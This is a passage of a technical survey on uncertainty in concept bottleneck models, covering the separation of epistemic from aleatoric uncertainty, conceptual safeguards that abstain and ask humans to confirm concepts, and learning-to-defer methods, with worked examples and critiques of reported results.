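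The second term is the model's own bias. In tests of 17 methods, the rank correlation between estimated and true epistemic uncertainty ranged from 0.16 to 0.69. Every method tracked the spread better than the full sum, so the estimates largely missed the bias. The tests covered only regression, where the output is a number, but CREDENCE can miss bias for the same reason. If a concept is certainly present and all five heads return 0.2, the variance is zero even though the gap between their prediction and the true probability is large.

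*Position* (2025) calls current epistemic uncertainty methods fundamentally incomplete and shows that a strongly biased model overestimates aleatoric uncertainty. When a model is too simple to fit the data, the aleatoric score includes error from the pattern the model missed, which belongs in the epistemic score.

### The case against separating them

The strongest recent objection is a proof by Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, that no function of the model's predicted distribution p alone can identify epistemic uncertainty. They define epistemic uncertainty as the KL divergence of p from p\*, the true distribution of answers to the same input, which measures how far the prediction is from the truth. They define aleatoric uncertainty as the entropy of p\*. The result holds because every prediction is compatible with a truth that matches it exactly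 and with another that is far away.

They show that disagreement within an ensemble does not solve this. Applied to the earlier example, with KL divergence in bits, their argument gives:

| Head probabilities | True probability | Variance | Epistemic uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| All 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Half 0.1, half 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Half 0.1, half 0.9 | 1 | 0.16 | 1 |

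The variance is the same whether the average is exactly right or badly wrong. If no input were ambiguous, the true probability would always be 0 or 1, and an average of 0.5 would always mean the model was missing something. Tomov and colleagues prove that entropy and ensemble disagreement are informative in that case. Both measures fail when some inputs are ambiguous, which is when one needs to separate missing knowledge from ambiguity.

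Their experiments with language models are consistent with the proofs. For questions with several valid answers, they estimated p\* from how often each answer occurs with the question's keywords in Wikipedia. They then used disagreement between three language models to rank pairs of questions by epistemic uncertainty. The ranking was correct at least 85% of the time for questions with a single answer, but only about 51% and 59% of the time for the two sets of ambiguous questions, where guessing would give 50%. The Wikipedia counts only roughly approximate the true p\*, but the proofs do not depend on them.

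One can dispute the definition. In the third row of the table, the average is right only because opposite errors cancel, which the model cannot detect. Wizgall and colleagues argue that a model with little data should count as uncertain even when its prediction happens to be correct, which is why their definition averages over all functions that fit the data. By that standard, the variance of 0.16 may be appropriate. The second row is a problem under either definition, because the heads agree and are all wrong.

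### A reply with separate training targets

Mukherjee, Kloft and colleagues (2026), who include three of CREDENCE's four authors, answer the objection in *Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models*. They point out that the proof covers only scores computed from the prediction, and they introduce a CBM with two additional heads. The epistemic head learns to predict the size of the concept error, and the aleatoric head learns the entropy of the annotators' answers. The heads share no trainable parameters, and neither head's own loss changes the other. On CEBaB, the correlation between the two scores was 0.05, compared with 0.79 for an ensemble. The epistemic score had a correlation of 0.35 with error, and the aleatoric score had a correlation of 0.74 with annotator entropy.

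Several people's answers to the same input are a good basis for the aleatoric score because they contain information about p\* that a prediction lacks. If the annotators of similar texts nearly always agree and the model still returns 0.5, the uncertainty must come from the model.

It works less well for the epistemic score, because the error that the epistemic head learns to predict mixes both kinds of uncertainty. Suppose a concept is present in exactly half of the texts like this one and the model correctly returns 0.5. The label is always 0 or 1, so the error is always 0.5. If the concept is certainly present and the model returns 0.5 because it lacks knowledge, the error is also 0.5. The epistemic head should therefore give both cases the same score. Mukherjee, Kloft and colleagues assume in one proof that the target has the ambiguity subtracted, but their training loss does not subtract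 it. A system could still use both scores to distinguish the cases, since only the first should have a high aleatoric score.

The low correlation is also partly due to a penalty in the main experiments that pushes it towards zero. In runs on CEBaB without the penalty, the correlation between the scores was still low, at 0.18, but the epistemic score's correlation with error was only 0.018. On GoEmotions, the aleatoric score did not track annotator entropy at all. Removing the penalty may not be the only cause. Label accuracy on CEBaB was 58.6% in these runs instead of 82.3%, and the penalty acts only on the uncertainty heads, so other settings probably differed too.

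Uncorrelated scores can still be inaccurate. When Mukherjee, Kloft and colleagues removed both the penalty and the constraint that gives the heads different features, the correlation between the scores on one set of ambiguous questions rose from 0.07 to 0.85, but the aleatoric score tracked the true ambiguity much better, at 0.91 instead of 0.45. In the benchmark of Wizgall and colleagues, the true aleatoric uncertainty and the true spread correlated at 0.42 on average, so a method that forces its scores to be uncorrelated can distort them. Mukherjee, Kloft and colleagues acknowledge that separate heads do not guarantee meaningful scores.

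### What to collect, and whom to ask

A high epistemic score does not show which data to collect. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that some non-aleatoric uncertainty remains no matter how much data of the kind seen in deployment is collected, but can be removed by a single observation of another kind. The two-digit task in the previous section is similar, because a labelled digit is needed to settle which is which. *JUCAL* (2026) notes that measuring additional features can reduce aleatoric uncertainty too, as a second photograph of the crow would.

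*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that the two terms conflate several quantities, and proposes starting from the decision and the consequences of getting it wrong. Deferral then depends on whether the model is likely to be wrong and whether the person asked knows more than the model does. The epistemic score gives some evidence of whether the model is likely to be wrong, while the aleatoric score is more useful for judging whether the person knows more. If the aleatoric score is high for "black legs", someone looking at the same photograph probably can't answer, so the system should ask a person who saw the bird or do without the concept.

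CUB labels concepts by species, so a photograph in which the bird's legs are hidden gets the same leg labels as one in which they are visible. An ambiguity head could not learn from these labels that the hidden legs are ambiguous. Using CREDENCE for birds would therefore require labels for individual photographs, such as the probabilities in CUB-S. Even with those labels, the head's ambiguity score would be arbitrary on an unfamiliar infrared photograph, as ProbCBM's variance would be.

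## Abstaining and asking a human to confirm concepts

CREDENCE and most of the earlier models change the concept predictor to get a better uncertainty score. In *Classification with Conceptual Safeguards*, Joren, Marx and Ustun (2024) keep an ordinary CBM and add two rules for using its probabilities, one for when to abstain and one for which concepts a human should then check. They call the result a conceptual safeguard. Its basic version handles yes-or-no labels, such as whether a skin lesion is a melanoma.

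### How a safeguard works

1. Train the concept predictor on images and concept labels, and separately train the label predictor on the true concept labels.
2. Calibrate both on held-out data, for example with Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve from a model's scores to the observed frequencies.
3. Combine their outputs into ȳ, the probability that the label is "yes".
4. Answer "no" if ȳ is below a threshold τ and "yes" if it is above 1 − τ. Otherwise abstain.
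5. After abstaining, ask a human whether certain concepts are present, replace their probabilities with 0 or 1, and return to step 3.

With τ = 0.2, the system answers only when it is more than 80% confident. At τ = 0 it never answers, and at τ = 0.5 it answers nearly everything. The aim is to answer as many inputs as possible while keeping selective accuracy above a target.

Step 1 is the independent training described in the first section. Joren and colleagues require it because a label predictor trained on predicted concepts can learn to rely on the errors in those concepts, and correcting a concept then makes the label prediction worse.

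### Why calibration guarantees selective accuracy

If ȳ is calibrated, the system's selective accuracy is at least 1 − τ. The proof is short. Calibration means that among all inputs with ȳ = t, a share t has the label "yes". The system answers "yes" only when t is above 1 − τ, and this answer is right with probability t. It answers "no" only when t is below τ, and this answer is right with probability 1 − t, which is also above 1 − τ. Selective accuracy is the average of these probabilities over the answered inputs:

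P(right | answered) = E[max(ȳ, 1 − ȳ) | answered] ≥ 1 − τ

The bound is often loose because selective accuracy equals the *average* confidence of the answers, while 1 − τ is the lowest confidence the system accepts. Suppose half of the answers have confidence 0.99 and half have 0.85. With τ = 0.16, the system gives all of them and is right 92% of the time, although the bound guarantees only 84%. Someone who wants 92% accuracy and sets τ to 0.08 loses half of the answers unnecessarily. It is better to choose τ on held-out data, which Joren and colleagues also suggest for poorly calibrated models.

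Poor calibration can weaken the guarantee by more than the ECE, because the ECE averages over all inputs and the calibration error may all be among those the system answers. If the label probability has an ECE of 2% and the system answers 20% of inputs, selective accuracy can be as much as 10 percentage points (0.02/0.20) below the average confidence on the answered inputs.

The guarantee, like conformal coverage, holds only on average over all inputs. Joren and colleagues warn that abstention may widen differences between groups of patients.

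### From concept probabilities to a label probability

Like the hard CBM in the first section, the safeguard averages the label predictor f over all possible concept vectors, which Joren and colleagues call uncertainty propagation. For an image x and concepts c, the derivation is

p(y | x) = Σ_c p(y | c, x) p(c | x)

= Σ_c p(y | c) p(c | x)

= Σ_c p(y | c) Π_k p(c_k | x)

The first line holds for any model. The second assumes that the label depends on the image only through the concepts, and the third assumes that the concepts are independent given the image. The label predictor gives p(y | c), and the concept predictor gives each p(c_k | x).

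In an invented example with two concepts, the concept predictor gives a lesion a probability of 0.5 for irregular streaks and 0.9 for a blue-whitish veil, so q = (0.5, 0.9).

| Streaks | Veil | Weight | f (melanoma) | Weight × f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.0025 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.0900 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.0150 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 | 0.95 | 0.4275 |
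| Sum | | 1 | | 0.535 |

The prediction is 0.535, so with τ = 0.2 the system abstains. A system that rounded the concept probabilities first would get 0.95 or 0.20, depending on which way it rounded the 0.5. At 0.95, it would diagnose melanoma with more confidence than the image justifies.

The sum has 2^K terms for K concepts. For 17 concepts that is 131,072, which a computer handles easily, but for the 112 concepts of CUB it is about 5 × 10³³. With that many terms, the system has to estimate the sum by drawing random concept vectors and averaging f over them.

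### Which concept to confirm

Joren and colleagues choose concepts by how much an answer should change the prediction. The gain from confirming concept k is

gain_k = q_k (1 − q_k) × (prediction if k is present − prediction if k is absent)²

This is a variance. The prediction will take the first value with probability q_k and the second with probability 1 − q_k, and a quantity with two possible values has exactly this variance. For the lesion:

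| Concept | If present | If absent | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Streaks (0.5) | 0.885 | 0.185 | 0.25 × 0.70² = 0.1225 |
| Veil (0.9) | 0.575 | 0.175 | 0.09 × 0.40² = 0.0144 |

The system asks about the streaks. Either answer lets it decide, because 0.885 is above 0.8 and 0.185 is below 0.2. If it asked about the veil instead, there would be a 90% chance that the answer was "present", and the system would still have to abstain because 0.575 is between 0.2 and 0.8.

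The gain is also the expected drop in uncertainty about the label, as measured by ȳ(1 − ȳ), which is largest when ȳ is 0.5. Asking about the streaks should reduce this quantity from 0.249 to 0.126 on average, and the difference is the gain, 0.1225. So the rule picks the question that should reduce uncertainty about the label most, whereas ProbCBM's variance only shows which concept is uncertain, whether or not it matters for the label.

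The average of 0.885 and 0.185 is 0.535, the current prediction. An answer should move the prediction, but the direction can't be known in advance. *Learning to Receive Help* (2023) similarly notes that neither of two rules that look for the largest expected change in the predicted class's probability guarantees a shift towards the correct class. The gain also depends on the concept probabilities being well calibrated. If the concept predictor wrongly gives the streaks a probability of 0.99, the factor q(1 − q) drops from 0.25 to 0.0099, and the system will probably never ask about them.

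The formula does not include τ, which can lead to poor choices. Suppose the prediction is 0.5 and τ is 0.2. Confirming one concept would move the prediction to 0.7 or 0.3 with equal probability, for a gain of 0.04, but the system would abstain either way. Confirming another would move it to 0.95 with probability 0.1 and to 0.45 otherwise. The second concept's gain is only 0.0225, but it is the better choice if only one question is left, because the system would no longer abstain one time in ten.

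The safeguard works on a batch of images. It repeatedly selects the image and concept with the highest gain, subtracts the cost of that confirmation from the budget, and stops when the budget runs out. The cost can be higher for concepts that need an expert, but the procedure ranks by gain alone, not gain per unit of cost, so it may spend the budget on a few high-cost questions. It also compiles the whole list before anyone answers. No human has to be on call, but the list for the lesion might include the veil even if the answer about the streaks makes that question unnecessary.

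In *Measuring What Matters*, later work from the same group, the system asks one question at a time, divides each question's score by its cost, and stops as soon as it can answer. It also uses the absolute change in the prediction instead of the squared change, which gives less weight to unlikely answers with large effects.

Other rules need less computation. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* compared several on a standard CBM. On CUB, correcting the most uncertain concepts first took 12 corrections to halve the label error, compared with 43 in a random order. That rule runs the label predictor once, whereas a rule based on the expected change in the label distribution runs it 2K + 2 times, or 226 times for 112 concepts. The latter did best on photographs of skin disease, and it still costs little compared with an expert's time. The rule most similar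 to the gain formula picks the concept with the largest expected drop in the label's entropy. It did worse than a random order when the label predictor was trained on predicted concepts, which is another reason for the separate training that Joren and colleagues require. Sharing one budget across a batch, as the safeguard does, also worked better than giving every image the same number of corrections.

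### Answer rates on six datasets

Joren and colleagues tested the safeguard on six datasets. Two come from Derm7pt, with 17 concepts, for detecting melanoma and skin cancer more broadly. Two come from CUB, with 112 concepts, for recognising warblers and flycatchers. The last two are synthetic, with three concepts and moderate or high noise in the concept labels. The label predictor was a logistic regression.

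The table shows answer rates. The "no concepts" model predicts the label directly, and the baseline is a CBM without propagation. The last two columns use a confirmation budget of 20%.

| Dataset | τ | No concepts | Baseline | Propagation | Baseline, random confirmation | Propagation, targeted confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warbler | 0.05 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 74.0% | 30.0% | 90.0% |
| | 0.10 | 100% | 74.0% | 87.3% | 89.3% | 100% |
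| Flycatcher | 0.05 | 0% | 26.9% | 0% | 46.2% | 84.62% |
| | 0.10 | 82.7% | 44.2% | 36.5% | 46.2% | 100% |
| Melanoma | 0.05 | 0% | 0% | 4.3% | 8.6% | 52.86% |
| | 0.10 | 0% | 0% | 14.3% | 8.6% | 72.86% |
| Skin cancer | 0.05 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 6.1% | 0% |
| | 0.10 | 0% | 0% | 36.6% | 15.9% | 39.02% |
| Synthetic, less noise | 0.05 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| | 0.10 | 32.3% | 32.3% | 32.3% | 33.9% | 44.66% |
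| Synthetic, more noise | 0.05 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| | 0.10 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 11.17% |

Targeted confirmation makes the largest difference. On melanoma at τ = 0.05, the baseline answers nothing, propagation raises the answer rate to 4.3%, and targeted confirmation raises it to 52.86%. The exception is skin cancer at the same threshold, where the full safeguard answers nothing and the baseline with random confirmation answers 6.1%.

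Propagation alone helps on warblers and the skin tasks, but on flycatchers at τ = 0.05 it lowers the answer rate from 26.9% to 0%. With a 20% confirmation budget, propagation helps on flycatchers too, raising the answer rate from 46.2% to 63.5% when the concepts to confirm are chosen at random. Choosing them by gain instead adds another 21 points.

When no human is available, the model without concepts often answers more cases. On flycatchers at τ = 0.10, it answers 82.7% of cases, against 36.5% for the CBM with propagation. Joren and colleagues acknowledge that a traditional selective classifier may be preferable when the concepts miss much of what matters for the label.

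### Reading the rates with the accuracy curves

The table gives answer rates at fixed thresholds but no accuracies. A higher rate is an improvement only if the additional answers are right, so one has to read the table with the accuracy–coverage curves that Joren and colleagues plot for each dataset. They conclude from these curves that the safeguard generally improves both answer rate and selective accuracy. The drop to 0% on flycatchers could be appropriate, because averaging makes overconfident predictions less extreme and the baseline may have been too confident about the birds it labelled.

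Some of the rates are hard to reconcile with fixed thresholds. With a 10% budget, the full safeguard's rate on melanoma is 38.57% at τ = 0.05 and at 0.10, and 100% at 0.15. If the thresholds were fixed, every remaining image would have a confidence between 0.85 and 0.90. The figures would make more sense as the highest answer rate at which selective accuracy was still at least 1 − τ. If so, the 0% on flycatchers means that the system made a mistake among its most confident answers.

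Under either reading, the test sets are small. The melanoma rates are all multiples of 1/70, which suggests a test set of 70 images, so 4.3% would be three images and 52.86% would be 37. The same calculation gives 52 images for flycatchers, 82 for skin cancer and 150 for warblers. Showing with 95% confidence that a system is at least 95% accurate requires at least 59 images, even if the system answers every one correctly, so the flycatcher test set is too small to show this.

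Small samples may also explain why a larger confirmation budget sometimes seems to make results worse. On flycatchers at τ = 0.05, the full safeguard answers 100% of images with a 10% budget, 84.62% with 20% and 100% with 50%. The large gains from confirmation on melanoma are probably real, because they appear at every threshold and budget, but their exact size is uncertain.

### When the assumptions fail

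Propagation can give the wrong label probability when it treats concepts as independent. Suppose a label is "yes" exactly when two concepts are both present, and each has a probability of 0.2. Propagation gives 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so with τ = 0.05 the system answers "no", with an estimated 96% chance of being correct. If the two concepts always occur together, the true probability of "yes" is 0.2, and the answer is wrong 20% of the time. This can happen even when both concept probabilities are perfectly calibrated, so calibrating the two stages separately does not ensure that ȳ is calibrated.

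The concepts must be independent given the predictor's outputs as well as given the image. A concept predictor that cannot detect either concept may return 0.2 for both, and then its errors occur together, much as with the two digits in the section on masked diffusion. A joint model such as SCBM could supply p(c | x) in the second line of the derivation, making the third line unnecessary. The gain formula still works if the system updates the other concepts' probabilities for each possible answer.

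When the label is predicted only from the concepts, an incomplete concept list mainly causes the model to answer fewer cases, as long as new cases resemble the training data. The label predictor learns how often each concept vector goes with each label, so it becomes less confident when the list lacks an important concept. Having a human correct the listed concepts cannot make up for the missing one. In *A Closer Look*, correcting every concept on the skin disease photographs still left an error of around 29%.

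The guarantee can fail if the missing concept varies in new ways. In *Measuring What Matters*, a CBM classified invented robots partly by their feet, but its training data included only six of the ten foot shapes. Robots with an unseen shape had all foot concepts marked absent. After a perfect source corrected every concept, the model classified 77% of these robots correctly, compared with 92% of the others. Because no concepts would be left to confirm for these robots, a safeguard might well let the model answer.

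The guarantee applies to all predictions the system acts on, including those it makes after a human has answered. If the system asks questions until ȳ passes the threshold τ, it tends to stop when an error has made ȳ too extreme. This lowers selective accuracy when the probabilities are approximate, though it would do no harm if they were exact. The held-out data used to choose τ should therefore go through the same rounds of questions.

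Joren and colleagues assume that people can verify every concept without error, an assumption the next section examines. But even a careful person may be unable to see a concept in an image, so the system needs a way to record that. *A Closer Look* tested the common practice of marking invisible parts as absent. On CUB images where the model had already predicted every concept correctly, doing this raised label error to more than seven times its original level. If a birder can't see the crow's legs, the safeguard should keep its own probabilities for the leg concepts and ask about a different concept.

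### Counting the human's work

A higher answer rate is worth little if people have to check dozens of concepts to achieve it. *Measuring What Matters* therefore defines work saved as the answer rate minus the share of concepts that a human checks, averaged over all inputs. The test task was to decide whether a picture of a completed Sudoku is valid. It has 27 concepts, one for each row, column and block, and a board is valid only if all 27 are correct. The systems had to reach 99% selective accuracy.

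| Model | Image | No help: answer rate | Up to 3 concepts: answer rate | Work saved | All concepts: answer rate | Work saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBM | Sharp | 79.8% | 84.0% | 81.9% | 88.5% | 74.5% |
| CEM | Sharp | 72.5% | 82.0% | 80.5% | 89.5% | 86.1% |
| ProbCBM | Sharp | 79.5% | 82.5% | 80.3% | 92.9% | 80.5% |
| CBM | Coarse | 58.8% | 70.6% | 66.6% | 88.5% | 66.6% |
| CEM | Coarse | 36.4% | 44.9% | 41.6% | 64.7% | 53.4% |
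| ProbCBM | Coarse | 39.6% | 46.5% | 40.5% | 66.3% | 26.5% |

A network without concepts answered only 2.6% of the sharp boards and 4.3% of the coarse ones, so the concepts help here even before a human confirms any. Having a human confirm a few concepts saves some more work, but confirming all of them can take more work than it saves. For ProbCBM on coarse images, confirming all of them raises the answer rate by 27 points but lowers the work saved by 13 points.

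For the CBM, ProbCBM and the energy-based CBM, between 38% and 49% of the deferred sharp boards stayed deferred even after a human had checked all 27 concepts, because the label predictor remained uncertain about boards that break only a few rules. Replacing the learned label predictor with a known rule, such as "all 27 must hold", could remove this uncertainty. Where no such rule exists, a system should predict the label for both possible answers before asking a human about a concept, and hand over the whole case if no set of answers would let it decide.

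Small concept errors also add up quickly. Each concept predictor was only a few points less accurate on the coarse images, but the share of boards with at least one wrong concept rose from a quarter to more than half.

### Using several models to decide when to ask

Propagation assumes that a single model's concept probabilities are correct. *Parameter-Efficient Construction of the Rashomon Slice for Concept Bottleneck Models* instead trains ten CBMs with similar accuracy but constrains them to differ in their concept predictions. The system abstains when too few of them agree on the label. It then asks an expert about a concept, gives more weight to the models whose predictions matched the answer, and checks the weighted vote again.

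For instance, suppose two models have equal weight and give "yes" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2. The expert then confirms a concept to which the models had given probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. If the system multiplies each model's weight by the probability it gave to the expert's answer, the weights become 0.9 and 0.1, and the combined probability rises from 0.55 to 0.83. One answer changes each model's weight on every other concept, which the original safeguard cannot do.

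This version answered more cases, more accurately and with fewer questions, in recognising dermatofibroma, a benign skin growth, as it had on the beaver images. It did better than both the original safeguard and ten models trained from different random starts. The concepts for this dataset came from an automatic pipeline, not from dermatologists, so the test provides little evidence about real experts. Agreement among models is also not a calibrated probability, so the guarantee of 1 − τ does not apply.

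### Abstaining on single concepts

The guarantee covers only the label, and a system can reach the right diagnosis from wrong concepts. *ReCAP* (Nahiduzzaman, Bab-Hadiashar and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens in five kinds of medical images. With the strongest earlier method, 27.1% of correct diagnoses relied on at least one wrong concept. The paper's method reduced this to 9.6% and was slightly more accurate at diagnosis.

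The system gets its answers from the concept predictor rather than a human. It reads the predictor's outputs one at a time and stops once the diagnosis is clear enough. The predictor abstains on a concept if its output varies too much between MC dropout runs, and the system treats "no answer" as a third possible reply. At the end, the system drops any concept that the diagnosis does not need.

Much of the improvement comes from using fewer concepts, 2.0 per image on average instead of 4.7. In a simulation where every concept had the same error rate, all methods were about equally reliable when they used the same number of concepts. Uncertainty scores alone did not ensure reliability, since two earlier methods that exclude or penalise uncertain concepts did worse on average than one that ignores uncertainty.

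Nahiduzzaman and colleagues' rule for choosing the next concept could also be useful for choosing what to ask a human. It picks the concept that distinguishes the most pairs of cases with different diagnoses. Suppose a label is "yes" when exactly one of two findings is present, and each finding has a probability of 0.5. Learning about one finding leaves the prediction at 0.5, so its gain in the safeguard is zero, even though the two answers together would settle the label. Under the pairwise rule, the first finding separates half of the pairs and the second separates the rest.

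They prove that choosing concepts one at a time in this way separates at least 1 − 1/e, or 63%, as much of the total weight of such pairs as the best strategy with the same number of concepts. The proof does not require independent concept errors, but it does assume exact probabilities. In simulations with such a pair of findings, the rule reached 80% accuracy after two concepts and nearly its maximum after three or more, while choosing by information gain stayed between 70% and 81% for two to seven concepts. With only one concept, the rule did worse than information gain, at 51% against 62%. It also favours concepts that split cases evenly, even if they are barely informative about the diagnosis, and it lost its advantage when the simulated findings did not interact. A safeguard whose label predictor is a logistic regression without interaction terms would gain little from the new rule,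 because it cannot represent the interaction between such findings.

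## Learning when a human should supply a concept

The safeguard's rule for choosing a question assumes that the human's answer will be right. In *Measuring What Matters*, two simulated helpers corrected the concepts of a CBM that classified invented robots, and each was right about 80% of the time. One was equally accurate on every concept, and its corrections gave the CBM 42% of the gain that perfect answers would have given. The other, a language model, gave it only 11%. Most of the language model's errors were about whether a robot has knees. Both it and the concept predictor did no better than chance on that concept, so it was the one that needed correcting most often. When the researchers swapped the two helpers' answers about knees, the helpers' gains were also swapped.

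People and models can also find the same inputs hard. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, showed 198 people camera-trap photographs that a model had deferred and asked whether each contained an animal. Without seeing the model's prediction, people were right on 66.3% of the images the model had classified correctly but only 50.5% of those it had got wrong, where guessing would give 50%. *DeCoDe* (2025) criticises deferral systems that treat humans as a safe fallback, because people differ in expertise and in how well they know the task.

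*Learning to defer* takes the human's accuracy into account. It trains a classifier together with a selector, which decides for each input whether the classifier or the human answers. A wrong answer from either costs 1, and asking the human costs an extra λ, between 0 and 1. Let a be the probability that the human is right on inputs like this one. Deferring then has an expected cost of λ + 1 − a, so the best selector defers when

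a − λ > the model's own probability of being right

With λ = 0.1, three concepts in a bird photograph might look like this:

| Concept | Concept probability | Model right | Human right | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black legs, hidden by grass | 0.5 | 50% | 50% | Keep |
| Red belly, in shade | 0.7 | 70% | 90% | Ask |
| Hooked beak | 0.2 | 80% | 85% | Keep |

The legs are the most uncertain concept, but asking about them is pointless if the human can only guess. If the human is always right, the rule becomes the safeguard's threshold with λ in place of τ.

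### A model that skips its own concepts

An earlier design let a CBM abstain on its concepts without involving a human. In *Learn to explain yourself, when you can*, Lockhart, Magazzeni and Veloso (2022) gave the concept predictor an extra output that predicts the label directly from the image. If the highest concept probability is above 0.75, the label predictor uses the concepts. Otherwise, the system discards them and returns the direct prediction without an explanation.

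The researchers tested this "Sidecar" CBM on tasks whose concepts are the ten classes of a well-known dataset. In one task, the model identifies the object or animal in a small photograph and then predicts whether it is a living thing. They removed increasing shares of the concept labels from the training data.

| Concept labels removed | Label accuracy, CBM | Label accuracy, Sidecar | Cases with an explanation |
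|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 94.6% | 96.4% | 65.3% |
| 25% | 87.6% | 95.9% | 42.3% |
| 50% | 84.3% | 95.6% | 11.0% |
| 75% | 50.4% | 95.5% | 0.5% |

An ordinary network without concepts reached 95.4%, so the Sidecar model in the last row is practically a black box. The concepts it did show were mostly right, with F1 scores above 90%.

The score behind the switch may reflect missing labels rather than doubt about the image. On handwritten digits, the share of explained cases fell to 0.1% when 75% of the labels were missing, although the remaining quarter should be plenty to learn to read digits. A likely reason is that training counted a missing label as "absent". Only a quarter of the clear 3s would then have the label "3", so the best probability to predict for that concept on a clear 3 would be 0.25.

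The switch also suits only tasks where exactly one concept is present. On CUB, a single confident prediction of "black wings" would pass the threshold even if the other 111 concepts were uncertain. When the system skips the concepts, a person also has no concept predictions to correct.

### A "defer" output for every concept

*Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models* (Pugnana, Massidda et al., 2025) uses learning to defer for each concept and for the label. For a concept such as "black legs", the concept predictor returns three probabilities instead of one. They are for "present", "absent" and "defer", and they sum to 1. If "defer" has the highest probability, the human supplies the concept's value. The label predictor has one output for each class and one for "defer".

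Training requires a record of what the human answered for each input. For a concept with true value v, the loss is

−log p(v) − (1 − λ) log p(defer)

if the human was right, and

−log p(v) − λ [log p(present) + log p(absent)]

if the human was wrong. The first case rewards deferring, less so when λ is high. The second rewards not deferring.

We can work out which outputs this loss favours. Suppose that a share q of similar images have the concept, and that the human is right on a share a of them. The average loss is lowest when the outputs are proportional to

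- present: q + λ(1 − a)
- absent: (1 − q) + λ(1 − a)
- defer: (1 − λ)a

"Defer" is then the largest output exactly when a − λ is greater than both q and 1 − q, which is the rule above. For the red belly, the outputs are 0.39, 0.17 and 0.44, so the system defers to the human. In their experiments, Pugnana and colleagues used the asymmetric softmax, a variant of this loss that favours the same decisions.

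The "defer" output therefore measures how the human's accuracy compares with the model's, and is not a concept uncertainty in the usual sense. At λ = 0, dividing it by the sum of the other two outputs gives an estimate of a. The penalty also changes the concept probability, so a threshold chosen for an ordinary CBM would no longer be suitable. For example, if q is 0.9, the human is right half the time and λ is 0.5, "present" gets 77% instead of 90% of the probability not assigned to "defer".

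### When the loss is consistent

The goal is to minimise the number of mistakes plus λ for each deferral. Gradient descent cannot minimise this total directly, so training uses the smooth loss above as a surrogate. A surrogate is *consistent* if whatever minimises it also minimises the original total. Earlier work had proved consistency for a single deferring classifier. Pugnana and colleagues extend the proof to many classifiers by showing that a sum of losses is at its minimum when each loss is, provided that no two losses share parameters.

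The concept and label predictors must therefore train independently, so that label errors can't affect how concepts are predicted. The concept predictors also must not share trainable layers, because a change that improves predictions of "black legs" could then worsen predictions of "red belly". To avoid training 112 large image networks, Pugnana and colleagues train one, freeze it, and fit a small separate network for each concept on its output. For CUB, they trained the large network to recognise species before freezing it, so its features may help a concept predictor infer the colour of hidden legs from the bird's species.

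The guarantee covers the total number of errors and deferrals, which gives every concept the same weight as the label. The system may therefore ask about a concept that has no effect on the label, which the expected-gain rule in the previous section would not do. It also decides whether to defer on each concept separately, so an answer about one concept doesn't update related concepts or make another question unnecessary. Pugnana and colleagues list this independence as a limitation, along with the assumptions of a single expert and an equal cost for concepts and labels.

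Collecting the human answers needed for training is a practical obstacle. For CUB, the person who will later receive the deferred concepts would have to give 112 answers per training photograph. If that person's answers also served as the true concept labels, they would be correct by definition, and the system would learn to defer too much.

### Experiments with perfect and fallible humans

The first test used a small synthetic dataset and a simulated human who is always right. With λ below 0.05, the system deferred every label and accuracy was 100%. As λ rose from 0.05 to 0.15, the system's answer rate for the label rose from 30.1% to 83.3%, while a black box that could defer went only from 6% to 55%. The system's accuracy fell but stayed above that of a standard CBM. These accuracies include the human's answers, so they measure team accuracy rather than selective accuracy. The higher answer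 rate does not necessarily mean the human had less to do, because the CBM could also ask about concepts.

The second dataset, cifar10-h, has 10,000 small photographs labelled by people. Pugnana and colleagues added 16 concepts, which cannot fully determine the class because some classes, such as deer and cats, have the same concepts. They assumed that people always get the concepts right, but for the class they used the real human labels, which are sometimes wrong.

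| System | Accuracy at λ = 0 | Accuracy at λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Defers on concepts and label | 98.4% | 82.9% |
| Defers on label only | 91.9% | – |
| Defers on concepts only | 90.7% | – |
| Deferring black box | 94.7% | 87.8% |

Deferral can thus compensate for an incomplete concept list when it carries no penalty. The full system still predicted 81.6% of the labels itself. But its lead over the black box at λ = 0 is partly due to the set-up, because only the CBM could ask for perfect concept values. At λ = 0.5, the rule never defers a yes-or-no concept, because the human would have to be more than 50 percentage points more accurate than the model. Even a perfect human can't be, since the model is right at least half the time. The system must then rely on its incomplete concepts, and the black box is five points better.

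On CUB, the simulated human always named the species correctly but could get concepts wrong, because its concept answers were drawn at random according to how certain the original annotators had been. For λ up to 0.05, accuracy was close to 100% because the human named nearly every bird. The answer rate was 74.6% at λ = 0.10 and 88.9% at λ = 0.50. Across these values of λ, letting the system defer concepts did not significantly improve label accuracy over deferring only the label. Concept accuracy levelled off at about 94.9%.

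Pugnana and colleagues interpret this as the system adapting to the human's competence. That is plausible, since a fallible human can improve little on a concept predictor that is right 95% of the time. However, the shared labels bias the comparison. The original annotations often differ from the shared labels, sometimes because people reported what the photograph shows. Training would treat these reports as human errors, so the system would be trained to rely on the model instead.

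The label's "defer" output on CUB is also hard to interpret. In independent training, the label predictor is trained only on true concept vectors, which identify the species perfectly, so at any λ above zero the best rule on the training data never defers the label. But at λ = 0.05, the loss above is lowest when the predictor gives 0.51 to the right species and 0.49 to "defer". This margin is so small that slightly wrong concepts may change the decision, and the observed answer rates depend on how the network handles concept vectors unlike any in its training data.

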